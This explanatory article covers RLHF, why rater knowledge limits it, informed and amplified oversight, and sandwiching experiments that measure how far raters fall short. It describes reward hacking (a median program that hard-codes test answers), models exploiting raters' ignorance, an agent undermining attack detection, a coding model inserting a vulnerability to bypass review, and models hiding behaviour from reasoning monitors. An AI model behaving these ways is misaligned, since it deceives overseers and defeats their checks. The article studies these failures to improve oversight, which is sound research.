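# Training AI models on human feedback so that evaluators can verify what the model knows

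## How human feedback trains a model, and why the rater's knowledge limits it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In RLHF, a person reads two answers from the model to the same request and marks the better one. After many such judgements, training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that people mark as better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, credit the method with a central part in landmark models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

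Training on human feedback assumes that the rater can tell which answer is better. Most people can judge a thank-you letter, but many cannot judge a medical opinion or a computer program, and training then pushes the model towards whatever looks good to them. A model that knows more than its raters can get high ratings for wrong answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

A model goes through two stages of training before anyone rates its answers. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate answers that people wrote to sample requests. Good examples are expensive to write, and there is no single correct answer to imitate for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Comparing answers is much easier than writing them, for both people and models. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human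 feedback, Lambert gives this as one of the main intuitions for why preference data works so well.

Developers sample two or more of the model's answers to each request and show them to a rater, a person who scores or compares outputs to produce a training signal. The rater usually answers on a scale, for example from 1 for "A is much better" to 5 for "B is much better". Training commonly uses only which of the two answers the rater preferred.

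The next step turns these choices into numbers. Suppose that every answer has some quality score r, which nobody observes directly, and that a rater tends to choose the answer with the higher score but sometimes slips. The standard way to write this down is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here P is a probability, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A scores one point higher, the rater picks A in 73% of comparisons, and if A scores three points higher, in 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

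A reward model supplies the scores. Developers usually make one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices. The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, which makes the method practical because the language model can train on far more answers than people could read.

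Suppose raters choose A over B in a share p of comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the model's scores r satisfy r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. More comparisons therefore average out individual raters' random mistakes but don't correct a mistake that most raters share. With more data, the reward model only reproduces that mistake more precisely.

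An example from Liu and colleagues shows how the rater's knowledge matters. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. A rater who follows the news would choose it because they know who the president is, but one who doesn't can judge only how the answers are written, and might as easily prefer the short, confident one. Lambert adds that the preferred answer need not be correct, because the rater only has to think it better than the alternatives, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

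### Training against the reward model

In the last stage the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well. Write π(y) for the probability that the model under training gives answer y to a particular request, and π0(y) for the probability that the starting model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning, gives it. Training seeks the π that maximises

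E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

averaged over requests. E[r(y)] is the expected reward, the average score of answers drawn from π. KL(π ‖ π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of π(y) · ln(π(y) / π0(y)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. The positive number β sets the price of moving away.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will find answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2020 when it trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recounts in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman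 models* (2021) that optimising too hard against the reward model produced strange summaries that were repetitive or offensive, and that the researchers dealt with this by penalising distance from the human-written examples.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the training is aiming at:

π(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing π\*(y) for the right-hand side, we can rearrange the objective as β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. The trained model therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and more steeply when β is small.

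In practice, training only approximates this solution. The most widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, approaches it through many updates of limited size. Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the raters' comparisons themselves. This removes one source of error, but the raters still have the same gaps in what they know.

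### Raters who cannot program

Someone who has never written code might be asked to rate two programs that a model wrote to find the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order. Program A sorts the list and returns the middle value. Program B returns the number in the middle of the list without sorting, but it has neat comments, a friendly explanation and a sample run in which the list 1, 2, 3 gives 2. A programmer would see at once that the sort is missing, but this rater sees a tidy program with a correct example.

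The researchers also keep a set of hidden tests, which are inputs with known right answers that neither the raters nor the training process ever uses. Given the input 9, 1, 5, Program A correctly returns 5, while Program B returns 1. The researchers can compare the test results with the ratings to see whether the code that people thought worked actually does.

Some invented numbers show what training does with such ratings. Suppose the starting model writes a working program 90% of the time and a broken but polished one 10% of the time, and that within each group every program gets the same score. The solution above then gives the share of broken programs after training:

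| How often raters pick the broken program over the working one | Broken programs after training, β = 1 | Broken programs after training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (raters who read code) | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 50% (raters who cannot tell) | 10% | 10% |
| 73% (raters swayed by polish) | 23% | 86% |

When raters cannot tell the programs apart, training does not shift the model toward good or bad ones, however long it runs. Raters who are swayed by polish make the model worse, and the harm grows with stronger optimization. A model that wrote good code nine times in ten ends up writing bad code most of the time, even as its average rating rises. Lowering β helps when raters know the subject, but it causes the poor results in the bottom row, where polish sways them.

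The set-up adapts a project that Cotra proposed in the 2021 essay. In her version, people who cannot code have to find a way to match the feedback of expert software engineers. She called the design sandwiching because the model sits between people who know less than it does and people who know more.

Many programs can be checked with tests and don't need human raters. Developers already build training data from automatic checks in mathematics and in instruction-following, where a checker can confirm, for example, that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. The code example is useful because it has a known answer to grade against. It stands in for tasks such as legal advice, research summaries and business plans, where no such check exists and a person's judgement is the only signal available.

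### Why not train on results, or reject whatever is unclear

A developer could avoid the need for expert raters by training a model to maximise a business's quarterly profit. Cotra, in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a call for research proposals, explains why this could be dangerous in a capable model. The easiest way to raise profit may be to steal, manipulate whoever keeps the records, or capture the industry's regulator so that the business can sell shoddy products. With any simple measure, the most effective strategy may be to gain enough power to tamper with the measuring instruments.

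Some simple measures are safe enough to train on. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned from wins and losses alone, and a win at Go is exactly what its designers wanted. Profit, however, is a proxy for some other goal, and the two diverge when a model is trained hard to increase profit. Results can also arrive too late to train on, as with a plan whose effects take decades to appear.

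With human feedback, a rater inspects what the model proposes to do and estimates how good it would be, all things considered, before the financial results are known. Blatant theft gets a low rating even if it would make money. A model can also earn credit for explaining why its proposal will help, which keeps people better informed and more in control. But this protection depends on the rater understanding the proposal. Cotra gives the example of complicated financial contracts that amount to theft. A rater who cannot follow the contracts has no reason to mark them down.

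Telling raters to penalise anything they do not understand would waste the knowledge that makes the model valuable. In the code example, raters who do not understand code would have to reject nearly everything. If they applied the rule more sensibly, it would push the model towards programs simple enough for a layman to follow, and a fast, correct program that uses an unfamiliar method would be rated below a slow one. Cotra points out that such models would be much less valuable than they could have been, and that rivals trained on profit might push them out of the market. Developers would then return to the outcome measures they had set out to avoid.

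The rule is also vaguer than it sounds. Raters foresee only some of an action's consequences, so "understood" is a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. Refusing what nobody can check may still be justified where a mistake would be grave. But as a general policy, this caution can last only if competitors adopt it too, or if somebody finds a way to help raters understand more.

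### Where the research programme came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty in blog posts before he led OpenAI's summarisation work, and called it informed oversight. One of his examples is a system that paints. A judge who sees only the finished painting may reward plagiarism. The judge can check which pictures the system opened if it consults a stored library, but not if it has absorbed them into its parameters. Similarly, a guard can watch every bit that crosses a computer network and still not know whether the traffic is an attack. Christiano concluded that whoever gives the reward must know what the system knows. Ideally, then, the system would have an informed rater, who understands every reason behind an output and has unlimited time to reflect on it.

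OpenAI's summarisation project showed that the basic method worked on language. In Cotra's account, the trained model wrote better summaries than Reddit users had written for their own posts. Much of the gain came from training the raters, checking their quality, combining their votes, and putting the question in an easier form. But the model never went much beyond what those raters could evaluate, so the project did not explore the raters' limits. The pipeline it used has since become standard. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI-generated preference data behind the latest models is not public, so it is harder to establish how much of the feedback still comes from people.

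Cotra's 2021 essay turned this difficulty into a line of research. Her example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, which had been trained on a large amount of writing about illness. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt in the style of a random internet user. She asked how people who know less medicine than the model could train it to give the best advice it can, and how they could tell that it was doing so. She expected the objection that companies would do this work anyway for profit. She replied that companies pick easy tasks and hire the best raters they can find, whereas this research deliberately excludes the best raters to learn what the others can achieve with help.

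That autumn Open Philanthropy offered to fund such work. Asya Bergal announced the call on the forum LessWrong on 28 October (abergal 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*). Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited applications for up to $1 million over two years, due in January 2022. It listed inadequate human feedback as one of several ways in which training on people's ratings could fail. Others included systems that deliberately deceive their raters, and systems that behave well in training but pursue something else afterwards. Better-informed raters most directly address inadequate feedback. Open Philanthropy later recommended about $15.7 million across all its research directions, and 7 of the 23 recipients it names worked on enhancing human feedback.

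Cotra wrote the part of the call on human feedback. She suggested settings in which the rater is at a disadvantage that researchers can study:

- Raters who know no economics or computer science reward a model for explaining those subjects accurately.
- Raters judge an agent in a virtual world that is partly hidden from them, or that runs on rules they do not understand.
- Raters judge translations from a language they cannot read.
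- A model trains on a mixture of human feedback and an outcome measure, such as money won in a negotiation game, where lying pays and the raters cannot reliably catch it.

She also proposed four strategies. First, developers could train helper models that point out flaws in an answer or fetch relevant information for the rater. In the code example, a helper might run the median function on an unsorted list and show the result. Second, they could break a hard judgement into smaller questions that a rater can answer with confidence. Third, they could train on ratings made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then test whether the model also satisfies people who have thought for five hours. Fourth, they could build automatic checks that discard ratings that are probably wrong or give more weight to those that are probably right. She particularly wanted studies of how each technique's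 results change with the amount of human labour, since a method that needs ever more hours from raters as models improve would soon become impractical.

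## The standard: feedback from a rater who knows everything the model knows

All four of Cotra's strategies aim at better ratings, so comparing them requires a definition of the best possible rating. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) offers one. It counts a model's behaviour as misaligned when the behaviour causes harm for reasons the model's designers would not endorse. This could not happen if the designers knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and correctly endorsed those outputs every time. Shah and colleagues call this the principle of informed oversight, using Christiano's earlier name for the problem.

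### What the model "knows"

"Knew" is in quotation marks because it covers more than a model could state. Shah and colleagues say an output has an intrinsic reason when the AI system could in principle predict its cause, so that the cause lies in the system or its training. A reason the model cannot put into words still counts if researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations) to detect it. A system that marks down loan applicants from a minority group has an intrinsic reason for doing so, even if its explanations never mention the group. Shah and colleagues compare such reasons to a person's unconscious biases.

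The principle does not cover harms whose causes the model could not have known. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. The joke does harm, but the model could not have known about the funeral, and Shah and colleagues class the harm as a mistake. They also class it as a mistake when a model designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties. A rater who knew only what the model knew would approve the compound too, so a project needs other safeguards against these accidents, such as deploying the model in stages.

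In Christiano's account, the rater has to learn which facts the model knows, and above all everything it knows about how good a proposed action is. That is a lot to learn, but it doesn't require working out how the whole network operates.

### Why such ratings would be enough

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, put the idea in formal terms. An agent chooses an output y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer, whose real concern is the value U(y) of the output. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, then the agent maximises the value by maximising the reward. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the agent cannot predict which way the overseer's estimate will err. With K for everything the model knows, we can write the condition as

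E[B(y) − U(y) | K] = 0 for every output y

where E[… | K] is the expected value given K. The expected rating of each output then equals its expected value, so the output with the highest expected rating is also the best one as far as the model can tell.

The condition is weaker than endorsing outputs correctly every time, because the rater can make mistakes as long as the model has no information that would let it exploit them. Suppose that two plans are worth 6 and 4, given everything the model knows. If a rater cannot see the flaw in the second plan and always overrates it by 3 points, the ratings are 6 and 7, and training favours the worse plan. Another rater is often wrong by 3 points, but is too high as often as too low, and nothing the model knows indicates which, so the expected ratings are still 6 and 4. Training on this rater's scores is slower because they are noisy, but it favours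 the better plan.

An intelligent rater does not necessarily know everything the model knows. jessicat points out that supervision can be difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the system. A senior auditor may know far more about accounting than a clerk and still not know which invoice the clerk made up.

### One output at a time

Requiring a person to know everything behind all of a model's outputs is very demanding, and Shah and colleagues set a smaller aim that covers a single input and its output. The person's feedback on that pair should be as good as that of a rater who understands every reason behind the output and can reflect without limit.

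Shah and colleagues call research towards this aim amplified oversight. It uses AI systems to help people judge outputs that they could not judge alone. Suppose a model drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether they contain a flaw. The person would then know one relevant thing that the model may have known, but would still be far from knowing everything the model knows. The method therefore depends on the second AI finding every important flaw.

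Many researchers call this work scalable oversight and define it by the problem they want to solve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to use limited human oversight effectively in training, and that Samuel Bowman and colleagues asked in 2022 how to supervise systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The paper reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, but this is weak evidence about what the companies do, since they publish little about their training data. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results of amplified oversight so far promising but mixed.

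The standard includes a condition about reflection because people who have all the relevant information can still judge badly. Shah and colleagues list several human biases that could affect ratings, including giving more weight to whatever was read first or last and preferring answers that match the rater's own views. Raters who are tired, or who struggle to assess the content, may assume that longer answers are better, and a reward model trained on their choices will then reward length. Mathematical work on oversight often leaves this problem out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal guarantees for debate between AI systems define correctness by the human's judgements. Its own guarantees allow for human error in carrying out checks. They depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly, and both rates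 have to be supplied for each application.

### Why seeing everything is not enough

In Christiano's example, an agent defends a computer system, and the owner gives it a high reward whenever it looks as though no attack took place. Training then favours actions that lead the owner to conclude that there was no attack. The agent can achieve this by stopping attackers or by undermining the mechanisms the owner would use to notice an attack. Like the guard who watches every bit cross a network, the owner could have a complete record of the traffic and still not know which of these happened.

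The agent's extra understanding comes from training, which adjusts its parameters to help it choose well-rewarded actions. Recognising patterns in network traffic helps it do this. The owner could study the same data, which Christiano accepts is a reason to think the problem may be soluble, but the owner might not discover everything the agent has learned. Training can also lead the agent to exploit a gap in the owner's understanding because doing so scores well, even if the agent has no wish to deceive and never represents the owner as someone to fool.

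Readers of Christiano's posts suggested two simpler remedies. The first was for the owner to see whether an action worked and reward it if it did, without knowing why. This brings back the original problem, because the agent may have information that the action only looked successful. The second was for the owner to ask for an explanation of each action. But if training has shaped the explanation to win approval, it will give the reasons in favour of the action, and the owner may need to hear the reason against it.

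A third suggestion was that the owner should ask, "How much would I approve of this if I had thought of it myself?" People who work out a plan themselves usually know why they expect it to succeed, and they have not searched thousands of candidates for the one they would be most likely to approve. Training a model on the owner's approval does something close to that search, so the owner has less reason to trust their first impression of the model's plan.

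### One program and three raters

The standard is easier to apply to a short piece of code. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that finds the median of a list and supplies three visible tests: the list 1, 2, 3 should give 2, the list 8, 2, 6 should give 6, and the list 5, 9, 4 should give 5. The model writes a program with a table of those three lists and their medians. If the input matches an entry, the program returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns the middle number without sorting the list first. A comment describes the table as a cache of common inputs, which programmers do use to save time.

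A hurried rater runs the tests, sees three passes, reads the comment and approves. This is a false approval, meaning approval of a wrong output. Training on this rating rewards the model for hard-coding the answers.

An expert with a few minutes reads the code, becomes suspicious of the table, tries the list 9, 1, 5, gets 1 instead of 5, and rejects the program. In a project of ten thousand lines, the table might sit in a separate data file that looks like sample data, and the expert could easily miss it. The table alone doesn't prove the program is wrong, since it would be harmless in a program that sorted every other list correctly.

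An informed rater would know that the model had read the tests, that it built the table to pass them, and that the rest of the program fails on most lists. They wouldn't have to discover this by happening to inspect the right thing. They would also consider what the developer wanted. The table would be a good answer if the program were only going to receive those three lists, but the developer asked for a program that finds medians, and the tests were samples of the lists it should handle.

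If the model had left out the sorting step by mistake, a rater who knew only what the model knew might have missed it too, but an expert would have found it with one well-chosen test. Informed ratings are meant to stop a model from exploiting what its raters don't know, so the project still needs tests to catch errors that the model hasn't recognised.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a rater can read it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of a far more capable model, and that even the weaker GPT-4o-mini detected a nontrivial amount of reward hacking. OpenAI ran the monitoring while the stronger model trained, and it revealed faults in the training tasks that developers could then fix. If the model that wrote the median program had reasoned about matching the test inputs, the hurried rater could have read there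 what the expert had to find by experiment. But the written reasoning may leave out things the model knows. Shah and colleagues warn against using such a monitor as a training signal, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour and keep doing it.

### Substitutes for the informed rater

Nobody can hire an informed rater, so a project has to choose a substitute and measure its ordinary raters against that.

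| Substitute | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | Knowledge of the subject | The model's reasons, and anything the model has learned that no expert knows |
| An expert with more time | Knowledge of the subject and a good part of the reflection | The model's reasons, which extra hours may not uncover |
| Hidden ground truth, such as tests that neither raters nor training use | A verdict that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the output | Why the model gave its answer, and any quality the tests don't cover |

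An expert is a good substitute for this rater while the model knows roughly what experts know. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose knowledge of proteins they believe far exceeds any human's. In such fields, an expert may mark down a good output because the reason for it is unfamiliar.

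Giving raters more time helps with errors they would correct on second thought. But it can take a lot of time, as the contract of several thousand pages shows, and it cannot supply facts that the output doesn't contain. An expert could study a finished painting for a week without learning which other pictures the model had learned from. If the expert's verdicts keep changing with more time, the early verdicts were a poor standard. Once the verdicts stop changing, the expert may have found the truth or may have run out of things to notice.

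Where it exists, hidden ground truth is the most reliable substitute for a fully informed rater. It would immediately expose the median program. But it can differ from an informed rater's judgment without a mistake in either. A doctor's recommendation may be right given all the available information and still turn out badly because of an unforeseeable reaction. An informed rater would approve the recommendation, but a record of outcomes would count it as wrong. Conversely, a program can pass every hidden test and still be unreadable or insecure. A project that has both tests and experts can learn from the cases where their results differ.

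Experimenters often hide a text from the rater and let an AI system quote from it, so a person who has read the whole text is a natural stand-in for the informed rater. Shah and colleagues like this setup because it is clear what the model knows and the rater doesn't. Its weakness is that it limits only the rater's knowledge, while future models may also reason better and be more persuasive than their raters.

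### Reasons that nobody can put into words

The standard requires understanding all the reasons behind an output, but some reasons may be impossible to put into words. A model can act successfully on statistical correlations it learned from a large dataset, or on concepts that have no short description. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do. Shah and colleagues write that most approaches to amplified oversight rely on AI-generated explanations or arguments, and that these methods should also take into account reasons that nobody can make explicit.

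One reply is that the rater needs the model's conclusions more than the reasoning behind them. An experienced nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse can warn a colleague without being able to say why. Similarly, a rater who learned that the model expects the accelerator to fail could reject the design without following the physics. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the standard depend on eliciting latent knowledge, which is information a model uses or represents but does not report. The rater would also need a reason to believe that the elicited answer is what the model actually expects.

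In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to state the general question of whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though humans fundamentally cannot understand them. He calls a question-answering system ascription universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose a rater has this property relative to the model, and the model picks plan 1 over plan 2 because plan 1 earns the higher rating. The rater then believes that plan 1 is better, and we should believe it too, because the rater is better informed than both the model and us.

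The argument depends on the assumption that people, with enough help, can eventually follow any reasoning that works. If they can, the standard is demanding but reachable. If they can't, there is a point past which raters cannot meet it, and it matters how close current models are to that point. Shah and colleagues leave open a wide range of possibilities, from ordinary RLHF being largely sufficient to effective oversight of a superhuman system being impossible.

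### Informed raters who disagree

The principle of informed oversight requires people to endorse outputs correctly, but it doesn't specify whose endorsement counts. Two people could fully understand a plan for a new city, think about it for as long as they liked, and still disagree because one wants quiet streets and the other lively ones.

Training requires a single number, so somebody has to combine the two opinions. Christiano discusses measuring how much each person cares against a common yardstick, such as the value to them of one extra dollar. The choice of yardstick makes no difference to what the model should do for a single person with settled preferences, but when a model serves several people, it determines how much each of them counts. A person who cares very little about money would put a huge dollar value on every decision, and the model would mostly serve that person. Christiano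 suggests a yardstick whose value is fairly stable, perhaps a mixture of a little of the person's time and a little of their income, and advises developers to think hard about any case where different yardsticks lead to very different behaviour.

Shah and colleagues treat most conflicts of this sort as a separate kind of risk, which arises between many people and organisations and which aligning any single model would not remove. They add that techniques for aligning a model to any chosen target would help governments that want to set the target. This reply is convincing for the median program, which no fully informed person would want. It is less convincing for political or moral advice, where choosing the target is most of the problem. Ratings in those areas are also hard to interpret, because if raters keep preferring answers that match their own opinions, the data alone won't show how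 much of that preference is bias that reflection would remove and how much is a real difference in values.

### Situations that training never covered

A model that received perfect feedback on every training output could still behave badly in new situations. Shah and colleagues distinguish two sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data encourages something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad outputs in new situations. They intend amplified oversight to address only specification gaming.

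Their example is a model that writes code and earns reward according to how many of its proposed changes get deployed after programmers review them. That reward fits both a goal of writing good code and a goal of getting changes deployed. Later the developers trust the model, give it more permissions and watch it less. A model with the second goal can now slip in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. An informed rater would not have rewarded changes with subtle faults, but the model's conduct under the new permissions would still depend on which goal it had learned.

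Defenders answer that good feedback is one part of a larger plan. Shah and colleagues add robust training, in which developers train the model on a wider range of inputs and search especially for those on which it fails. Christiano argues that this search also needs informed oversight, because a developer who produces a bad output on purpose still has to recognise it as bad.

Long tasks also make this standard harder to approximate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) observes that existing methods focus mostly on single turns, although AI agents now act over many steps. A rater might approve each step, such as copying a file, opening a connection and deleting a log, without seeing that together they amount to a theft. If the model planned the theft, an informed rater would know about the plan and reject the first step. A human expert who sees one step at a time doesn't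 know about the plan, so the gap between the standard and its practical substitutes grows with the length of the task. Christiano began with single actions because all of their difficulties carry over to sequences, which add more of their own.

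## Building a test that shows how far raters fall short

Experts, extra time and hidden tests can stand in for the informed rater, but somebody still has to measure ordinary raters against them. In a comment on Cotra's 2021 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against treating rising approval during training as evidence that the training worked. Outputs selected to please raters, he wrote, will also please the engineers and investors who decide whether the project succeeded. He expected that projects judged only by human feedback would produce the most impressive demonstrations but would be useless at best, because nobody involved could see the failure.

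He made an exception for Cotra's sandwiching design, because the experts who grade the result play no part in the training and can catch a model that has only learned to please the non-experts. But Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over from one subject to another would require major conceptual progress. As evidence, he pointed to a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, and her lawyer, who knows the law but not what she wants. Although people have faced this problem for centuries, he would still expect an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract.

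Cotra agreed that the experts, and any data from them, must stay out of training completely, and said she should have stressed this more. But she thought it was too early to call the problem very hard, since few people had worked on it, and that getting laypeople to match experts would impress mainstream researchers more than plain human feedback would. Another participant suggested that the business owner could write as good a contract as the expert after studying the relevant law for a year. Nobody would pay for that in practice, but AI systems might supply the equivalent of a year's thought cheaply. Experiments would support Wentworth if techniques that help laypeople judge code kept failing when researchers moved them to medicine or law.

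### The procedure

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic turned Cotra's proposal into a research procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The procedure would work as follows for the project in which people who cannot program rate a model's code.

1. **Choose the task.** The model must be better at the task than the raters, and experts or hidden answers must be better than both. The model should also have most of the necessary skill already, so that a little extra training would bring it out, but perform clearly worse when somebody simply asks. If the skill is missing, better supervision has nothing to bring out. A short pilot should confirm this ordering.
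2. **Keep the experts out.** The raters may use any tool, including the model, but no advice, labels or written material from experts. This rules out programming textbooks as well as programmers.
3. **Let the raters try a technique.** They supervise the model, look at the results, adjust, and stop when they are convinced that it does the task reliably. They have to make this decision without knowing whether they are right, as people supervising a superhuman model would.
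4. **Let the experts grade.** They compare the model with one trained under their own careful supervision. In the code project, hidden tests can do part of this work.
5. **Repeat with other techniques.** After several rounds, the researchers can report how often each technique fails and how harmful its failures are.

Developers can easily break the second rule without noticing. A developer could train the model on a large collection of expert medical advice and get a good medical assistant, but would not learn how to train one for subjects that lack such a collection. Repeated trials can also break the rule. If researchers try twenty techniques and keep the one with the best expert grades, the experts have in effect chosen the technique, even though they labelled no training data. The final trial should therefore use a new task and count only the first attempt. Bowman and colleagues also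 aim for a technique that people can apply correctly the first time, without feedback from experts.

The experts must also agree with one another. One reader of Cotra's essay asked what sandwiching would mean if the raters opposed abortion and the experts supported abortion rights. A difference in values would then look like a failure of oversight, so code, medical facts and translation make better tests than moral advice.

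### Ways to create the knowledge gap

Non-programmers who rate code have a real skill gap, but suitable raters and experts are expensive to find, so researchers often create the gap artificially.

| Method | How it works | What it fails to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | The model can read a text that the rater cannot | A model that reasons better than its rater, or knows things it can't show by quoting a passage |
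| Weaker judges | A weaker AI model takes the rater's place | Human tiredness, haste and bias |
| Short time | A capable rater gets a few minutes for a task that needs longer | Ignorance that more time would not cure |
| Planted flaws | Researchers insert errors, so they know which outputs are wrong | Errors that survive training because raters miss them |

Weaker models are cheap to use as judges and always available, so researchers can repeat an experiment across many pairs of models. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation also substitutes a weaker model for a human, using its labels to train a stronger one. But a technique that helps a small language model judge a large one may not help a person, because people make different mistakes.

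Researchers who plant flaws know exactly which flaws raters should find. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, told language models to hide a backdoor in a working program. The altered program had to pass its original tests, give a wrong output on one input that the attacker chose, and escape the notice of another model that inspected the code. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and real attacks may spread across several files. Training on ratings also favours whichever errors raters fail to notice, and those may not be the errors that somebody thought of planting. A rater who finds nine out of ten planted flaws may therefore still miss most of the flaws that training produces.

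A project can use one method to check another. The code project could get its main result from people who cannot program, and use planted flaws to test whether a technique helps them reject bad programs or only makes them more confident.

### Gap recovered, and what it leaves out

Suppose the code project collects 1,000 answers, each a program the model wrote. Hidden tests show that 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The raters approve 480 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones. They reject the other 200 wrong answers, so 680 of their 1,000 verdicts are correct, an accuracy of 68%. Experienced programmers reach 96% on the same answers, which is the ceiling because theirs is the best judgement available.

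The share of this distance that a technique closes is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (aided − unaided) / (ceiling − unaided)

The researchers then give the raters a tool that runs each program on extra inputs and shows the results. The raters approve 510 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Their accuracy is (510 + 300) / 1,000, or 81%, so they recover (81 − 68) / (96 − 68), or 46%, of the gap.

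In another trial, an AI assistant writes a fluent explanation of each program instead. The raters now approve 580 right answers and 220 wrong ones. The explanations have made them more likely to approve any answer, right or wrong, even though the explanations appear to help because accuracy is 76% and the gap recovered is 29%.

| | Right answers approved, of 600 | Wrong answers approved, of 400 | Accuracy | Gap recovered | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
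|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 480 | 200 | 68% | 0% | 29% |
| Tool that runs the program | 510 | 100 | 81% | 46% | 16% |
| Written explanation | 580 | 220 | 76% | 29% | 28% |

The last column gives a rough idea of what training would do. If training made the model produce only answers of the kinds that raters approved, in the same proportions, 29% of its answers would be wrong after unaided rating and 28% after rating with explanations. The explanations close more than a quarter of the accuracy gap but barely reduce the trained model's error rate. The result could be worse, because training reinforces whatever wins approval. If the explanations make one kind of broken program especially convincing, the model will learn to write more of that kind.

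Raters' accuracy also depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. If a better model got 900 out of 1,000 right, and unaided raters still approved 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, their accuracy would be 77% instead of 68%, even though they were no better at judging answers. A project should therefore report the share of wrong answers that raters approve alongside the gap recovered. In the example that share is 50% without help, 25% with the tool and 55% with the explanations.

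Small samples make the measure unreliable. If each condition uses a separate batch of 1,000 answers and the ceiling is known exactly, chance alone gives the tool's 46% a 95% range of about 35% to 56%. With 100 answers per batch, the range is about 5% to 75%.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes to answer, so they lacked time rather than knowledge. Each group of five answered 100 questions with help from a chat assistant, a language model with 52 billion parameters, and then a different 100 without it. They could question the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation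 when they suspected it of making something up.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By the formula above, an individual with the assistant recovered 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the reading test. Copying the model's best answers would have recovered 26% and 41%, so the participants added something of their own. Many asked for a quotation from the story and checked it, or asked the model separately whether each answer choice was true or false.

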